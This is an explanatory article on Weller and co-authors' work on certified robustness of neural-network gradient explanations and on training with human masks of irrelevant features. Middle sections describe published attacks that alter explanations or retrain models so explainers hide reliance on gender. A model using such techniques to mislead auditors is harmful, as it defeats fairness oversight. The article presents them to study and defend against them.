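# Adrian Weller and co-authors on robust explanations and learning from human explanations

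## Why can a neural network's explanation mislead, and why train on explanations at all?

Adrian Weller is a machine learning researcher who works on the trustworthiness of AI systems. His undated University of Cambridge profile page, *Adrian Weller*, lists him as Director of Research in Machine Learning at Cambridge and head of Safe and Ethical AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. He also directs the Trust and Society programme at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He was previously the Turing Institute's Programme Director for AI, and before that he held senior positions in finance.

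In 2023 Weller published two papers on explanations of neural networks, meaning accounts of which parts of an input mattered to a network's output. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Matthew Wicker, Juyeon Heo, Luca Costabello and Weller prove limits on how much small changes to an input or a model can change an explanation. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Vihari Piratla, Wicker and Weller train networks using people's annotations of which features are irrelevant. Wicker and Heo share first authorship of the first paper, and Heo and Piratla share it for the second. Weller is the last author of both, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher.

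In Wicker and his co-authors' paper, a person reads an explanation computed from a model in order to judge the model, and can be misled if the explanation is unstable or false. In Heo and Piratla's paper, the explanation goes the other way, from a person who knows something about the task and wants to correct the model. Training on that explanation can change how the model looks without changing what it does.

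### Weller on what explanations are for

In his essay *Transparency* (2017), Weller wrote that explanations help a developer debug a system, let someone check and challenge a decision about their loan or prison sentence, and let a regulator reconstruct a crash. He thinks such uses broadly benefit society provided the explanation is faithful, meaning that it conveys a true understanding and hides no important details. Yeung and Weller (2018) warned in *How is ‘transparency’ understood by legal scholars and the machine learning community?* that people struggle to understand or contest opaque decisions, which creates substantial risks of injustice.

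Weller sees harm when an explanation benefits someone other than its audience, as when a company explains a recommendation so that the customer will buy. He cites an experiment at a library copying machine, where people who asked to jump the queue without giving a reason succeeded 60% of the time. Adding "because I have to make copies", which adds no information, raised that to 93%, about as high as a real reason did. Even when an explanation is faithful, the company may have picked it from many because it suited its purposes. Full disclosure can also help people game a system, or expose private data. Weller treats transparency as a means to an end. If a driverless car passes its safety tests and accidents are extremely rare, he thinks it may make sense to proceed without fully understanding how it works.

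### The input gradient

Many explanations of neural networks start from the input gradient, the vector of rates at which a model's output or loss changes as each input feature changes slightly. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Suppose a lender scores applicants with f = 3x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is income and x₂ is debt in suitable units. The input gradient of the score is (3, −1) for every applicant, so a reader concludes that a unit of debt lowers the score a third as much as a unit of income raises it. For an applicant with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, multiplying each entry of the gradient by the feature's value gives 6 and −1, which add up to the score of 5. A gradient-based explanation uses numbers like these, computed from the input gradient, as measures of each feature's importance.

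Reading the slopes as an explanation is sound for a linear model, because they fully describe how the output changes with each input. A neural network is not linear, since it alternates weighted sums with a nonlinear function, very often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each ReLU is either on or off, and as long as none switches, the network computes one linear formula. Its output is therefore piecewise linear, and the gradient is constant within each piece but can jump at the border between two.

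Even a network with two hidden units can have misleading explanations. Let h₁ = ReLU(x₂), let h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and let the output be h₁ + h₂. For positive inputs, the output equals the larger of x₁ and x₂. At the input (1.01, 1.00), the output is 1.01 and the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that only x₁ matters. At (1.00, 1.01), the output is again 1.01, but the gradient is (0, 1), which suggests that only x₂ matters. Each gradient correctly gives the slope at its own point, but it is misleading if taken as a description of the neighbourhood.

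In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that score features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that a gradient can also be near zero for a feature that changes the prediction substantially, wherever the function is locally flat. They also cite earlier work that compared six explanation methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction.

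### Attacks on explanations

Between 2017 and 2020 several groups showed that an adversary could exploit these jumps. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for the change to an image that would most alter its explanation without changing the predicted label or changing any pixel by more than a small limit. Their search takes up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the difference between the explanations. One version lowers the importance of the pixels that ranked highest, and another concentrates importance in a region the attacker chooses. On two standard sets of photographs, they found images that looked identical to the originals and kept their labels but had very different explanations.

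Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made an image's explanation match a picture of their choice. They adjusted the image to minimise the sum of two terms: the distance between its explanation and the target, and the change in the network's output. In one example, they gave a photograph of a dog the explanation of a cat. They ran the attack on 100 images for each of six explanation methods. No classification changed, and the median change in the vector of outputs was around 0.001.

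Dombrowski and colleagues explain the cause geometrically. All the inputs that give the same output as the original image form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker who moves along this surface leaves the output unchanged, but the gradient turns as fast as the surface bends. They proved that, for networks with a smoothed version of the ReLU, the gradient's direction changes by at most the surface's largest curvature times the distance travelled along it. With true ReLUs, the surface has kinks, where the curvature is infinite. Smoothing the kinks when computing the explanation made the attack much harder, though a stronger attack might still succeed.

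An attacker who controls the model can make its explanations misleading without changing the input. Heo, Sunghwan Joo and Taesup Moon showed this in 2019, four years before Heo's two papers with Weller. According to Wicker and colleagues, Heo's team altered a network's weights so that its explanations were wrong for many inputs at once while its predictions stayed accurate.

Weller's own work on misleading explanations concerns discrimination. In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), with Weller as last author, attacked trained classifiers by training them further with an added penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to one sensitive feature, such as gender, averaged over the training examples. They then checked where that feature ranked under six explanation methods. On a standard income dataset, one gradient-based method ranked gender among the top five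 features for about 4,485 people before the attack and about 3 after it. For LIME, which probes a model by perturbing its inputs and does not use gradients, the number fell from about 4,029 to 29.

The models must still have been using the feature, because they scored higher than comparison models for which the authors held it constant. Across ten combinations of dataset and feature, the attack lowered test accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points and changed between 7% and 19% of individual predictions, effects the authors call small. It made some models less fair and others fairer. The experiments therefore show that a low score for gender is poor evidence of fairness, but not that the attack reliably makes models unfair in secret. In a toy example by the same authors, a model that ignores age accepts the two deserving older applicants and rejects the only deserving young one.

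Gradient regularisation (Grad-Reg), a 2017 method, penalises much the same quantity as this penalty does, but its purpose is to make models ignore irrelevant features rather than to mislead. But a function can be flat at the training examples and still change a great deal between them.

### Spurious features and the limits of more data

Sometimes an explanation correctly reveals a fault in the model. Weller mentions a classifier that reliably distinguished wolves from huskies in its test photographs, but whose explanations suggested that it might be relying on snow in the background. Snow would then be a spurious feature, or shortcut, meaning a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but that the model should not use.

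The standard medical example comes from chest x-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on images from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the others. Technicians place a small metal token in the corner of an x-ray to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two systems. They measured performance by the chance that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Ranking the images by hospital alone scored 0.861.

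A network trained on both hospitals' images scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third system in Indiana. To isolate the cause, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network scored 0.739 on their images and 0.732 on Indiana's. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals' images and 0.641 on Indiana's. The shortcut had raised the score a developer would see while lowering the score at a new hospital.

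Training on more varied data sometimes helps, but a new source of data can also bring a new shortcut. The network trained on both hospitals did better in Indiana than the networks trained on only one, which scored 0.725 and 0.756, though the comparison is rough because Indiana had only 39 positive images. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of adding data with four public x-ray collections and nine diagnostic labels. They trained a model on one hospital's images, then added a second hospital's images to the training data, and tested on both hospitals. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, with groups defined by hospital and presence of disease. The added data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases (43%), even though it made the training data more like the test data.

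This happens because disease rates differ between hospitals. When a developer pools images from two hospitals with different rates, a model can use the look of each hospital's scanner to predict who is ill, which it couldn't do with images from only one. In 37 of the 47 bad cases, accuracy rose for the patients whom a guess based on hospital would get right and fell for the rest, which is what reliance on this shortcut would produce. Compton and colleagues found that discarding images until the rates matched often helped, but didn't reliably fix the problem. Collecting images from similar places doesn't reliably fix it either. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models trained on x-rays from a single region still did well on their own data and poorly on outside data.

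Heo and colleagues add that collecting diverse data may be impractical in fields such as healthcare. They instead ask a person to supply both a label and a mask, which marks the irrelevant features of a training example, such as the pixels that show a hospital tag. Training on labels and masks together is called machine learning from explanations (MLX). Perturbation training, the version that Heo and colleagues favour, teaches the model to keep predicting correctly when the masked features change. However, a mask can only cover what a person recognises as irrelevant. Zech and colleagues divided their images into 49 regions and found that, on average, any one of about 36 regions was enough to identify the hospital with near certainty, so masking the metal token would leave most of those clues in place.

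### Interval bound propagation

Both papers have to establish what a network does over a whole range of inputs. The attacks above cannot do this. They resemble projected gradient descent (PGD), a step-by-step search for a damaging change within a limit, and a search that finds nothing may have missed the worst case. Interval bound propagation (IBP) instead passes lower and upper bounds through the network layer by layer. The final bounds are guaranteed to contain every possible output for that range of inputs.

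Suppose both inputs to the same two-unit network can lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. For a weighted sum, IBP computes the value at the centre of the input ranges, then adds and subtracts each range's half-width times the absolute value of its weight. The sum x₁ − x₂ is 0 at the centre and each half-width contributes 0.1, so the sum lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to these two limits gives the limits of h₂, 0 and 0.2. The other unit, h₁, lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so adding the limits of the two units puts the output between 0.9 and 1.3.

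The true output is the larger of the two inputs and never exceeds 1.1. The limit of 1.3 is safe but loose, because IBP adds the highest value of h₁, which requires x₂ = 1.1, to the highest value of h₂, which requires x₂ = 0.9. This looseness tends to grow with depth, and Heo and colleagues recommend using IBP in training only for small networks of fewer than four layers. The range for x₁ − x₂ includes zero, so the second ReLU may be on or off within the allowed inputs, and the gradient may be (1, 0) or (0, 1). If the whole range were above zero, no allowed change to the inputs could switch the unit off, and the explanation could not jump.

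## Can an explanation be guaranteed to hold under small changes?

IBP, as described so far, bounds a network's output. Wicker and colleagues extend the same calculation to the input gradient, which lets them prove a limit on how much an explanation can change under changes to the input, the model's weights or both. They then use this result to train networks whose explanations change less.

### What the guarantee covers

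Each feature xᵢ of an input x may move by at most εᵢ in either direction, so the allowed inputs form a box. Over this box, each entry of the input gradient has a smallest and a largest value, and the fragility δᵢ is the difference between them. An explanation is δ-input-robust if no entry's range is wider than the δᵢ stated for it. For changes to the model, the input stays fixed and each weight W may move by up to a fraction γ of its own size, from W − γ|W| to W + γ|W|. The explanation is δ-model-robust if the same condition holds over all these weights. Wicker and colleagues define both properties for the gradient of a loss but leave the choice of loss open. The examples below use the output itself.

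The set of reachable explanations contains every vector whose entries lie within their ranges, which may include vectors that no allowed input produces. For example, near a tie, the network that outputs the larger of two inputs has gradient (1, 0) or (0, 1), so each entry ranges from 0 to 1. The set is therefore a square that includes (1, 1), which is never the gradient. These extra vectors can prevent certification, but they cannot make a certificate false.

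An attacker may want an explanation close to a chosen vector, the target. The attack cannot succeed if even the nearest vector in the set is too far from the target. Wicker and colleagues measure distance by mean squared error, which treats each feature separately, so the nearest vector can be found one feature at a time. Its value for each feature is the target value if that lies within the range, and otherwise the nearer end of the range. For the square above and a target of (0, 3), the nearest vector is (0, 1) and the error is 2. If the attacker needs an error of 1 or less, no allowed change can succeed.

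An attacker without a target only wants to move the explanation far from the original, so the check uses the farther end of each range instead. If the original gradient is (1, 0), the farthest vector in the square is (0, 1), with an error of 1, so an attack that needs an error of 2 is impossible.

### Passing intervals backwards

To find the ranges, the method first runs IBP forwards and records limits on the input to every ReLU. The slope of a ReLU is 0 if its whole input range is below zero and 1 if the whole range is above. If the range includes zero, the slope may be anything from 0 to 1. The method then works backwards from the output, multiplying by slopes and weights layer by layer, as in an ordinary gradient calculation but with intervals in place of numbers. To multiply two intervals, it computes the four products of their end points and takes the smallest as the lower limit and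 the largest as the upper limit. (The paper's equations appear to swap the minimum and maximum, and they misprint one of the four products, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.) The calculation takes about as much computation as four forward passes through the network.

If f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x) and x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then in the forward pass 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the first unit's slope is between 0 and 1. The second unit receives x, which is positive here, so its slope is 1. In the backward pass, the first unit contributes twice its slope, or between 0 and 2, to the gradient, and the second contributes −1. The gradient therefore lies in [−1, 1], and δ is 2. These limits are exact, since the true gradient is −1 below 0.5 and 1 above it. If x lies between 0.6 and 0.8 instead, both slopes are 1 and the gradient is 1, so fragility is zero and no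 change to x within that range can alter the explanation.

The limits can also be much wider than the true range. Suppose two hidden units both compute ReLU(x) and the output is the first minus the second. The output and its gradient are then zero for every input. But when x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, IBP gives each unit a slope between 0 and 1 and ignores that the two slopes are always equal. It therefore puts the gradient between −1 and 1, so the certified δ is 2 when the true value is 0.

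In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) call a verification method sound if every property it reports as true holds, and complete if it also always reaches a correct verdict. IBP is sound but incomplete. When it gives no certificate, an attack may exist, or the limits may be too loose.

### A small error about tightness

When the weights can vary as well as the units' values, each layer multiplies two uncertain quantities. Wicker and colleagues bound these products with their Lemma 1. If one interval has centre a and half-width r, and the other has centre b and half-width s, the product is within |a|s + |b|r + rs of ab. This holds because if the actual values are a + u and b + v, their product differs from ab by av + bu + uv, whose absolute value cannot exceed that sum when |u| is at most r and |v| is at most s. For matrices, the same argument applies to each term.

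In an appendix, they state that the formula is exact except when one interval has its centre at zero and the other does not. The product of [0, 2] and [0, 2] contradicts this. Both centres and both half-widths are 1, so Lemma 1 gives 1 ± 3, or [−2, 4], but the true product lies in [0, 4]. The formula is also exact in the case they exclude. For example, it correctly gives [−2, 2] for [−1, 1] times [0, 2]. One limit is too far out whenever both intervals have a non-zero centre and a non-zero width, and the excess is twice the smallest of |a|s, |b|r and rs.

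The mistake does not affect soundness, and it matters little in practice. If only the input varies, the formula is exact because the weight intervals have no width. If the weights vary by 2.5%, as in the paper's medical tests, the excess in any single product with a weight is less than 2.5% of the interval's width. Wicker and colleagues prefer the formula for training because automatic differentiation software handles it more easily than repeated maximums and minimums. They note that the four-product method can tighten certificates at test time.

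### Training for stable gradients

Because the certified limits are differentiable, training can reduce them directly. The training loss is the usual loss plus a penalty of α times the sum of the certified δᵢ. The developer chooses the box size used in training, εₜ for inputs and γₜ for weights, and can test with a different size. An earlier method by Chen and colleagues (2019) instead penalises the largest gradient change that a PGD search finds, which may not be the largest possible.

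If the penalty on input changes reaches zero for an example, the gradient is constant throughout its box. If the loss is the network's output, the network is then linear in that box. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, Wicker and colleagues raised εₜ or γₜ until the whole classifier became linear. The method stabilizes explanations by simplifying the model, so some loss of accuracy is to be expected. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Piratla and Wicker, 2025) later combined robust explanations with human annotations of irrelevant features.

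### Tests on six datasets

Wicker and colleagues tested their training on two tables of financial data and four collections of small images.

| Dataset | Task | Reported loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Whether a person earns over $50,000 | None |
| German Credit | Good or bad credit rating | None |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | About 2 points per 0.01 of εₜ |
| DermaMNIST | Skin conditions, in colour | 5 points |
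| PneumoniaMNIST | Pneumonia in chest x-rays | 3 points |
| BloodMNIST | Blood disorders, in colour | 20 points |

On the financial data, the attacker tries to make a model look discriminatory, whereas Dimanov and colleagues studied how to conceal discrimination. An attack succeeds if it pushes gender into the five most important features. On Adult, attacks succeeded against networks trained normally and those trained with a penalty on the size of the gradient. Models trained on German Credit were generally harder to fool. On both datasets, only networks with certified training received certificates.

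For images, the attacker tries to concentrate the explanation in a five-by-five block of pixels near a corner. Wicker and colleagues certified that, for fully connected networks on MNIST, no image would have such an explanation, whatever its pixel values.

That result is hard to interpret because of the threshold for success. An attack counts as successful if its mean squared error from the target is at most 0.04. But for a target with 25 ones among 784 pixels, an all-zero gradient has an error of only 25/784, or about 0.032, so it would already count as a success. An appendix refers to Euclidean distance instead, under which the all-zero gradient is at a distance of 5 and only a near-perfect copy of the target would succeed. If the experiments used Euclidean distance, the certificates exclude a much narrower kind of attack than the wording suggests.

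For the medical images, they trained with εₜ and γₜ at 0.01 and tested with both limits at 0.025, so each pixel could change by up to 0.025 or each weight by up to 2.5%. Only certified training produced more than a trivial number of certificates. On BloodMNIST, it raised the share of images with a certificate against input changes from 0% to 73%, but accuracy fell by 20 points, a loss the authors think better tuning might reduce. On PneumoniaMNIST, the ordinary network resisted most attacks but received no useful certificates. Either the attacks missed some weaknesses, or the computed bounds were too loose to confirm that the network was stable.

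### Comparison with other training methods

In the abstract of their ICLR 2023 poster, Wicker and colleagues call theirs the only method that gave certificates on all six datasets. But in an appendix, they compare several methods under smaller changes, 0.0125 per pixel on MNIST and 0.02 on PneumoniaMNIST, and L2 regularisation also earned some certificates. L2 regularisation, which here penalises the squared size of the input gradient near each training example, came second to certified training. It probably earned certificates because a smaller gradient has less room to vary.

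Training for robust predictions also helps. This established method uses IBP to keep a network's predicted label from changing within a box, without directly constraining the gradient. Over 100 test images from PneumoniaMNIST, the average δ was 10.199 with ordinary training and 0.026 with robust-prediction training. Wicker and colleagues say that a gap of two orders of magnitude remains between this and their own method, but they don't report δ for theirs. The averages also don't account for the size of the gradients. If a network's gradients are all ten times smaller, so is its δ, even if its explanations change just as much in relative terms.

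They also tested whether explanations could reveal bias. They trained models on financial data that they had corrupted by giving favourable labels to a proportion of the majority group and unfavourable labels to the same proportion of the minority group. As they raised the proportion, the sensitive feature's share of the total gradient revealed the bias more readily under certified training than under the other methods. They suggest that local linearity is the cause, and warn that the method should not replace a proper fairness evaluation. On both datasets, the corruption increased the difference in how the models treated otherwise identical people, though its effect on fairness between groups was unclear on German Credit. No one tried to hide the bias in this experiment, so it doesn't show that certified training would reveal bias that a developer had tried to hide.

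The method handles fully connected and convolutional layers, but not pooling or batch normalisation, which many image networks use. The largest networks in the paper have a little over half a million parameters, and the authors say the limits it computes become too loose for a standard large network such as VGG16. Tighter methods exist, but exact ones need exponentially more computation. A certificate also applies only to weights inside its box. Someone who retrains a model to corrupt its explanations, as Heo did in 2019 and Dimanov's team did in 2020, has no reason to keep each weight within 2.5% of its old value.

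### Is a stable explanation a faithful one?

A NeurIPS (2019) referee for an earlier method of this kind wanted a clearer argument for why robust explanations are an important property of a model. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) raise the sharper objection that most measures of robustness compare the explanations of two similar-looking inputs regardless of whether the model's output has changed. If it has, perhaps the explanation should change too. When they added noise of at most 0.05 to each pixel of an image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies, although all of them stayed close to the original.

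Kiourti and colleagues therefore count two inputs as similar only if the model also gives them similar scores for the predicted class. They train a small image generator for each input to produce such neighbours. They compared explanation methods on a well-trained and a badly trained network, using three image datasets. A standard sensitivity measure, from a 2020 paper by Umang Bhatt, Weller and José Moura, ranked the methods differently for the two networks, while the new measure ranked them in the same order. However, the new measure allows the scores to differ by as much as 5. If the other scores stay the same, a difference of 5 multiplies or divides the odds of the predicted class by about 148, so the model's outputs for many of these neighbours may not be very similar.

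Their more troubling result is that SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity. Fidelity, also a measure from the 2020 paper, is how well the importance scores of a group of features predict the change in output from removing that group. Methods with low robustness, such as multiplying the input by its gradient, had higher fidelity.

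Wicker and colleagues have a good reply to part of this. Their certificate covers every input in the box, including all those with similar outputs, so it doesn't depend on a definition of similarity. It also applies to the network's actual gradient, not a smoothed substitute. Limiting how much the gradient varies also limits how wrong the explanation can be about the output. Let v be the gradient of the output at x. For any other input x′ in the box, v predicts a change in output of v·(x′ − x), and the true change can differ from this by at most the sum of δᵢ|x′ᵢ − xᵢ|. In the worked example, δ is zero between 0.6 and 0.8, so the gradient of 1 predicts every change in output there exactly.

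This kind of faithfulness is only local. Removing a feature, or flipping a yes-or-no attribute such as gender, usually takes the input outside a small box. Some models also have explanations that should change quickly. The explanation for the network that outputs the larger of two inputs should switch at a tie, and a penalty on δ can remove the switch only by changing what the network computes.

### Certified explanations in 2025 and 2026

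Wicker and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, their certificates were the first for general neural networks. But Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* that Levine, Singla and Feizi had already certified a noise-averaged version of the gradient in 2019. Such certificates are statistical, because they rest on random samples, and they apply to the averaged explanation, not the original one. Their advantage is that they scale to large networks, since they treat the network as a black box.

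Anani and colleagues certify individual pixels. They add random noise to an image 100 times, compute an explanation each time, and record whether each pixel falls among the most important K%. If it does so consistently enough, they can guarantee with 99.9% confidence that it stays in that group under any change within a stated total size. They tested 12 explanation methods on five large image classifiers. They could certify almost nothing with the plain gradient on the input pixels. The guarantees also cover only tiny changes. A change of the standard size in their tests, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each value by less than 0.0003.

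The same experiments showed that a stable explanation isn't necessarily useful. When Anani and colleagues computed gradients at the network's last spatial layer, a high proportion of pixels received certificates. They then arranged four images of different classes in a grid and checked whether the certified pixels for one class fell on the right image. For these gradients, the result was close to chance. The maps were stable because they showed nearly the same grid-like pattern each time. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and observes the output, did well on both tests.

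Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* that existing certificates are often conservative and rely on heavily smoothed classifiers, which lose accuracy. They offer a probabilistic guarantee that works with any model and any method of scoring features, and they find that mild smoothing balances accuracy and stability better than heavy smoothing.

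In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (NeurIPS 2025), Tao and Thakur showed how to impose exact constraints on gradients in much larger models, including the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3. They hold the on-or-off state of each ReLU fixed at a chosen input, which makes the gradient a linear function of the weights they edit. A standard solver then finds a small change to those weights that gives the required gradient. The guarantee holds only at the chosen inputs, so an attacker could still look for a very similar input with a bad explanation.

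Other researchers give up certificates to save computation. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) found in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that training with a larger learning rate made gradients more stable, while an explicit penalty on curvature took about four times as much computation. The benefit often did not carry over to explanations based on attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly a transformer combines different parts of its input.

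Some guarantees show that an explanation is correct for one input, not that it would stay the same for a neighbouring one. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes guaranteed bounds on SHAP values, which average a feature's contribution over all subsets of the other features. It uses linear bounds, which track how each quantity depends on the inputs and are usually tighter than plain intervals. On a dataset with 60 features, and so more than 10¹⁸ subsets, the method bounded the values to within 10% of the model's output in a median of 13 seconds, but it failed to get tight bounds on three smaller datasets.

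Another approach is to find a set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees the prediction however the remaining features change within a limit. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) takes this approach, which builds explanations by repeatedly checking whether a prediction can change. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) guards against attacks that change the prediction but leave the explanation the same, the opposite of the attacks above. None of these later methods gives a deterministic guarantee over a whole box for the plain gradient of a large network.

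## How can human explanations stop a model from using irrelevant features?

An explanation can be certifiably stable and still show that a model relies on an irrelevant feature, such as a hospital tag. To remove this reliance, machine learning from explanations (MLX) supplies a mask m with each training input x and label y. The mask has one entry per feature, which is 1 if a person considers the feature irrelevant in that example and 0 if not.

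Masks can differ between examples, since a tag may be in the left corner of one x-ray and the right corner of another. Drawing masks by hand is laborious, but Heo and colleagues note that software can produce them when the irrelevant feature appears systematically or is easy to recognise.

### Penalising the gradient on masked features

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the method that Heo's team calls Grad-Reg. Its loss for one example is

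prediction loss + λ · Σᵢ (mᵢ · ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ)² + weight decay,

where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k and weight decay is a penalty on large weights. The middle term is zero when the gradient is zero on every masked feature. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the irrelevant gradients rather than enlarge the relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

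Choosing λ is difficult because developers usually tune such settings on held-out data, which often contain the same shortcut as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction loss.

They tried the method on tiny colour images that a model could classify using either the corner pixels or the top row. Ordinary training always produced a model that used the corners. Masking the corners in about 5% of the examples made the model use the top row instead, and 50 masked examples were enough if every training batch included some.

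Ross and colleagues also considered changing the irrelevant features during training, but this requires someone to decide what changes to make for each kind of data. They acknowledged that input gradients are only "first-order explanations", which are linear approximations at a point.

### Why a zero gradient at the training points is not enough

Heo and colleagues object that Grad-Reg constrains the model only at the training points. Suppose a spurious feature x₂ is 0 in a training example labeled 0 and π in another labeled 10. The model f = 5(1 − cos x₂) uses only x₂ and fits both labels. Its gradient, 5 sin x₂, is zero at both points, so the gradient penalty is zero however large λ is. Yet moving x₂ from 0 to π/2 changes the output by 5.

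Model smoothing can prevent a model from relying only on the irrelevant feature x₂. A function of x₂ that starts flat, rises by 10 over a distance of π and ends flat must have a curvature of at least 40/π², or about 4.05, somewhere. If smoothing keeps the curvature below that, no function of x₂ alone can fit both labels without incurring a gradient penalty. But smoothing through weight decay affects the whole network, so it also limits how sharply the output can respond to relevant features.

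Heo and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a three-layer network on two-dimensional data in which the vertical coordinate was irrelevant. With Grad-Reg and no weight decay, the boundary between the classes was nearly vertical beside each training point but curved overall. Strong weight decay straightened it, while perturbation training produced nearly vertical boundaries without weight decay.

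They also observed that the gradient penalty can smooth the model too much. The easiest way to reduce the gradient on masked features may be to reduce it on all features.

### Training on perturbed inputs

In perturbation training, Heo and colleagues minimise, for each example,

ℓ(f(x), y) + ρ · max ℓ(f(x + ε⊙m), y),

where ℓ is the prediction loss, ρ is a weight, and the maximum is over all ε whose entries lie between −κ and κ. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, so only masked features move.

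In the cosine example with κ = π/2, the first training point can move to x₂ = π/2, where the model outputs 5 instead of 0, giving a squared error of 25. The second training point can move to the same x₂, where its correct output is 10. No function of x₂ alone can output both 0 and 10 at that value, so the model has to use another feature that separates the examples.

The choice of κ matters because perturbation training is also local, though over a wider area. With κ = 1, a model could output 0 for x₂ between −1 and 1, output 10 for x₂ between π − 1 and π + 1, and rise from 0 to 10 between those intervals. It would incur no penalty and still use only the spurious feature.

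For a neural network, finding the exact maximum is generally impractical, so Heo and colleagues test three approximations.

**Avg-Ex** adds random Gaussian noise to the masked features and averages the loss over several samples. When the noise is small, Avg-Ex is close to Grad-Reg. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, explain that for a model that already fits its data, training with small noise has the same average effect as penalising the squared gradient at each training point. In the cosine example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the average squared error by about 0.002, while a standard deviation of 1 raises it by about 8.9.

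PGD-Ex searches by projected gradient descent, with seven steps in the paper's experiments. In the cosine example, the search would fail if it started exactly at a training point, because the loss has no slope there. A random starting point avoids this.

**IBP-Ex** uses interval bound propagation to bound each class's score when the masked features vary by up to κ. It then computes the loss from the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for the others. For example, if the correct class scores between 1 and 3 and the only other class between 0 and 2, IBP-Ex uses scores of 1 and 2, which give the correct class a probability of 0.27. The loss computed this way is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss.

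In the first version of the paper, *Robust Learning from Explanations* (2023), Heo, Piratla and colleagues expected IBP to scale better here than in its usual applications, provided few features are masked. They were more cautious in the published version.

### Testing the two theorems

Heo and colleagues support their argument with two theorems about Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and the fitted function is the average of that distribution after it is updated on the data. Each feature has a length scale θ, which sets how far the feature must move before the output can change much. The theorems give 1/θ² a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, so its mean is α/β. A small α/β therefore means a smooth function. The theorems use two features, and the second, x₂, is spurious.

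Theorem 1 represents Grad-Reg by adding the information that the slope along x₂ is zero at every training point. If x₂ then moves by t, the theorem gives

f(x₁, x₂ + t) − f(x₁, x₂) ≥ (2tα/β) · Θ(x₁²x₂⁶ + t·x₁²x₂⁵),

where Θ(…) stands for a quantity that grows in proportion to the expression in brackets. The authors conclude that the model will ignore x₂ only if α/β is very small, which means strong smoothing.

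The theorem does not establish this, because it bounds a signed difference from below and so forces a large change only where the right-hand side is large and positive. The right-hand side cannot always be positive, because the fitted function is proportional to the labels, and reversing the sign of every label would turn every rise into an equal fall. Where the right-hand side is negative, a model that completely ignores x₂ satisfies the inequality. In the first version, which writes the bound as a sum over training points, Heo and colleagues remark only that the sum "need not be zero".

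The proof also has gaps. It averages over length scales while holding fixed some coefficients that depend on them, and it multiplies inequalities by those coefficients without showing that they are positive. The cosine example is a sounder basis for the argument, but it shows only that Grad-Reg can leave a large dependence on x₂.

Theorem 2 concerns perturbation training. It counts an input as covered if the model's loss there is below a small threshold. The coverage gap C is the greatest distance, measured along x₂, from any input to the nearest covered one. The theorem then gives

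|f(x₁, x₂ + t) − f(x₁, x₂)| ≤ 2C · (α/β) · d · M,

where M is the largest value of the function and d is, in the proof, the greatest distance along x₂ from any input to its nearest training point.

This bound still contains the smoothness term α/β, so smoothing also helps. With perturbation training, a small C can keep the bound low without much smoothing, but the theorem takes C as given and does not prove that training will make it small. According to the first version, IBP-Ex should bring C very close to zero, but its intervals extend only κ from each training point, and the model may not achieve a low loss throughout them.

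The bound also omits the threshold used to define coverage. If inputs count as covered when their squared error is below 0.01, a function could vary by almost 0.2 even when every input is covered. C would then be zero, and the theorem would wrongly imply that the function does not vary.

An appendix extends the argument about Grad-Reg to a two-layer ReLU network. The authors claim that if the gradient on the masked features is zero at every training point, moving those features by Δ changes the output by Θ((‖b‖² + ‖W‖²)‖Δ‖), where b and W are the weights of the two layers. Their derivation supports this only as an upper bound. It suggests that small weights limit the dependence on masked features, but not that large weights cause it, since a network with large weights on relevant features and zero weights on masked ones doesn't respond to the masked ones at all.

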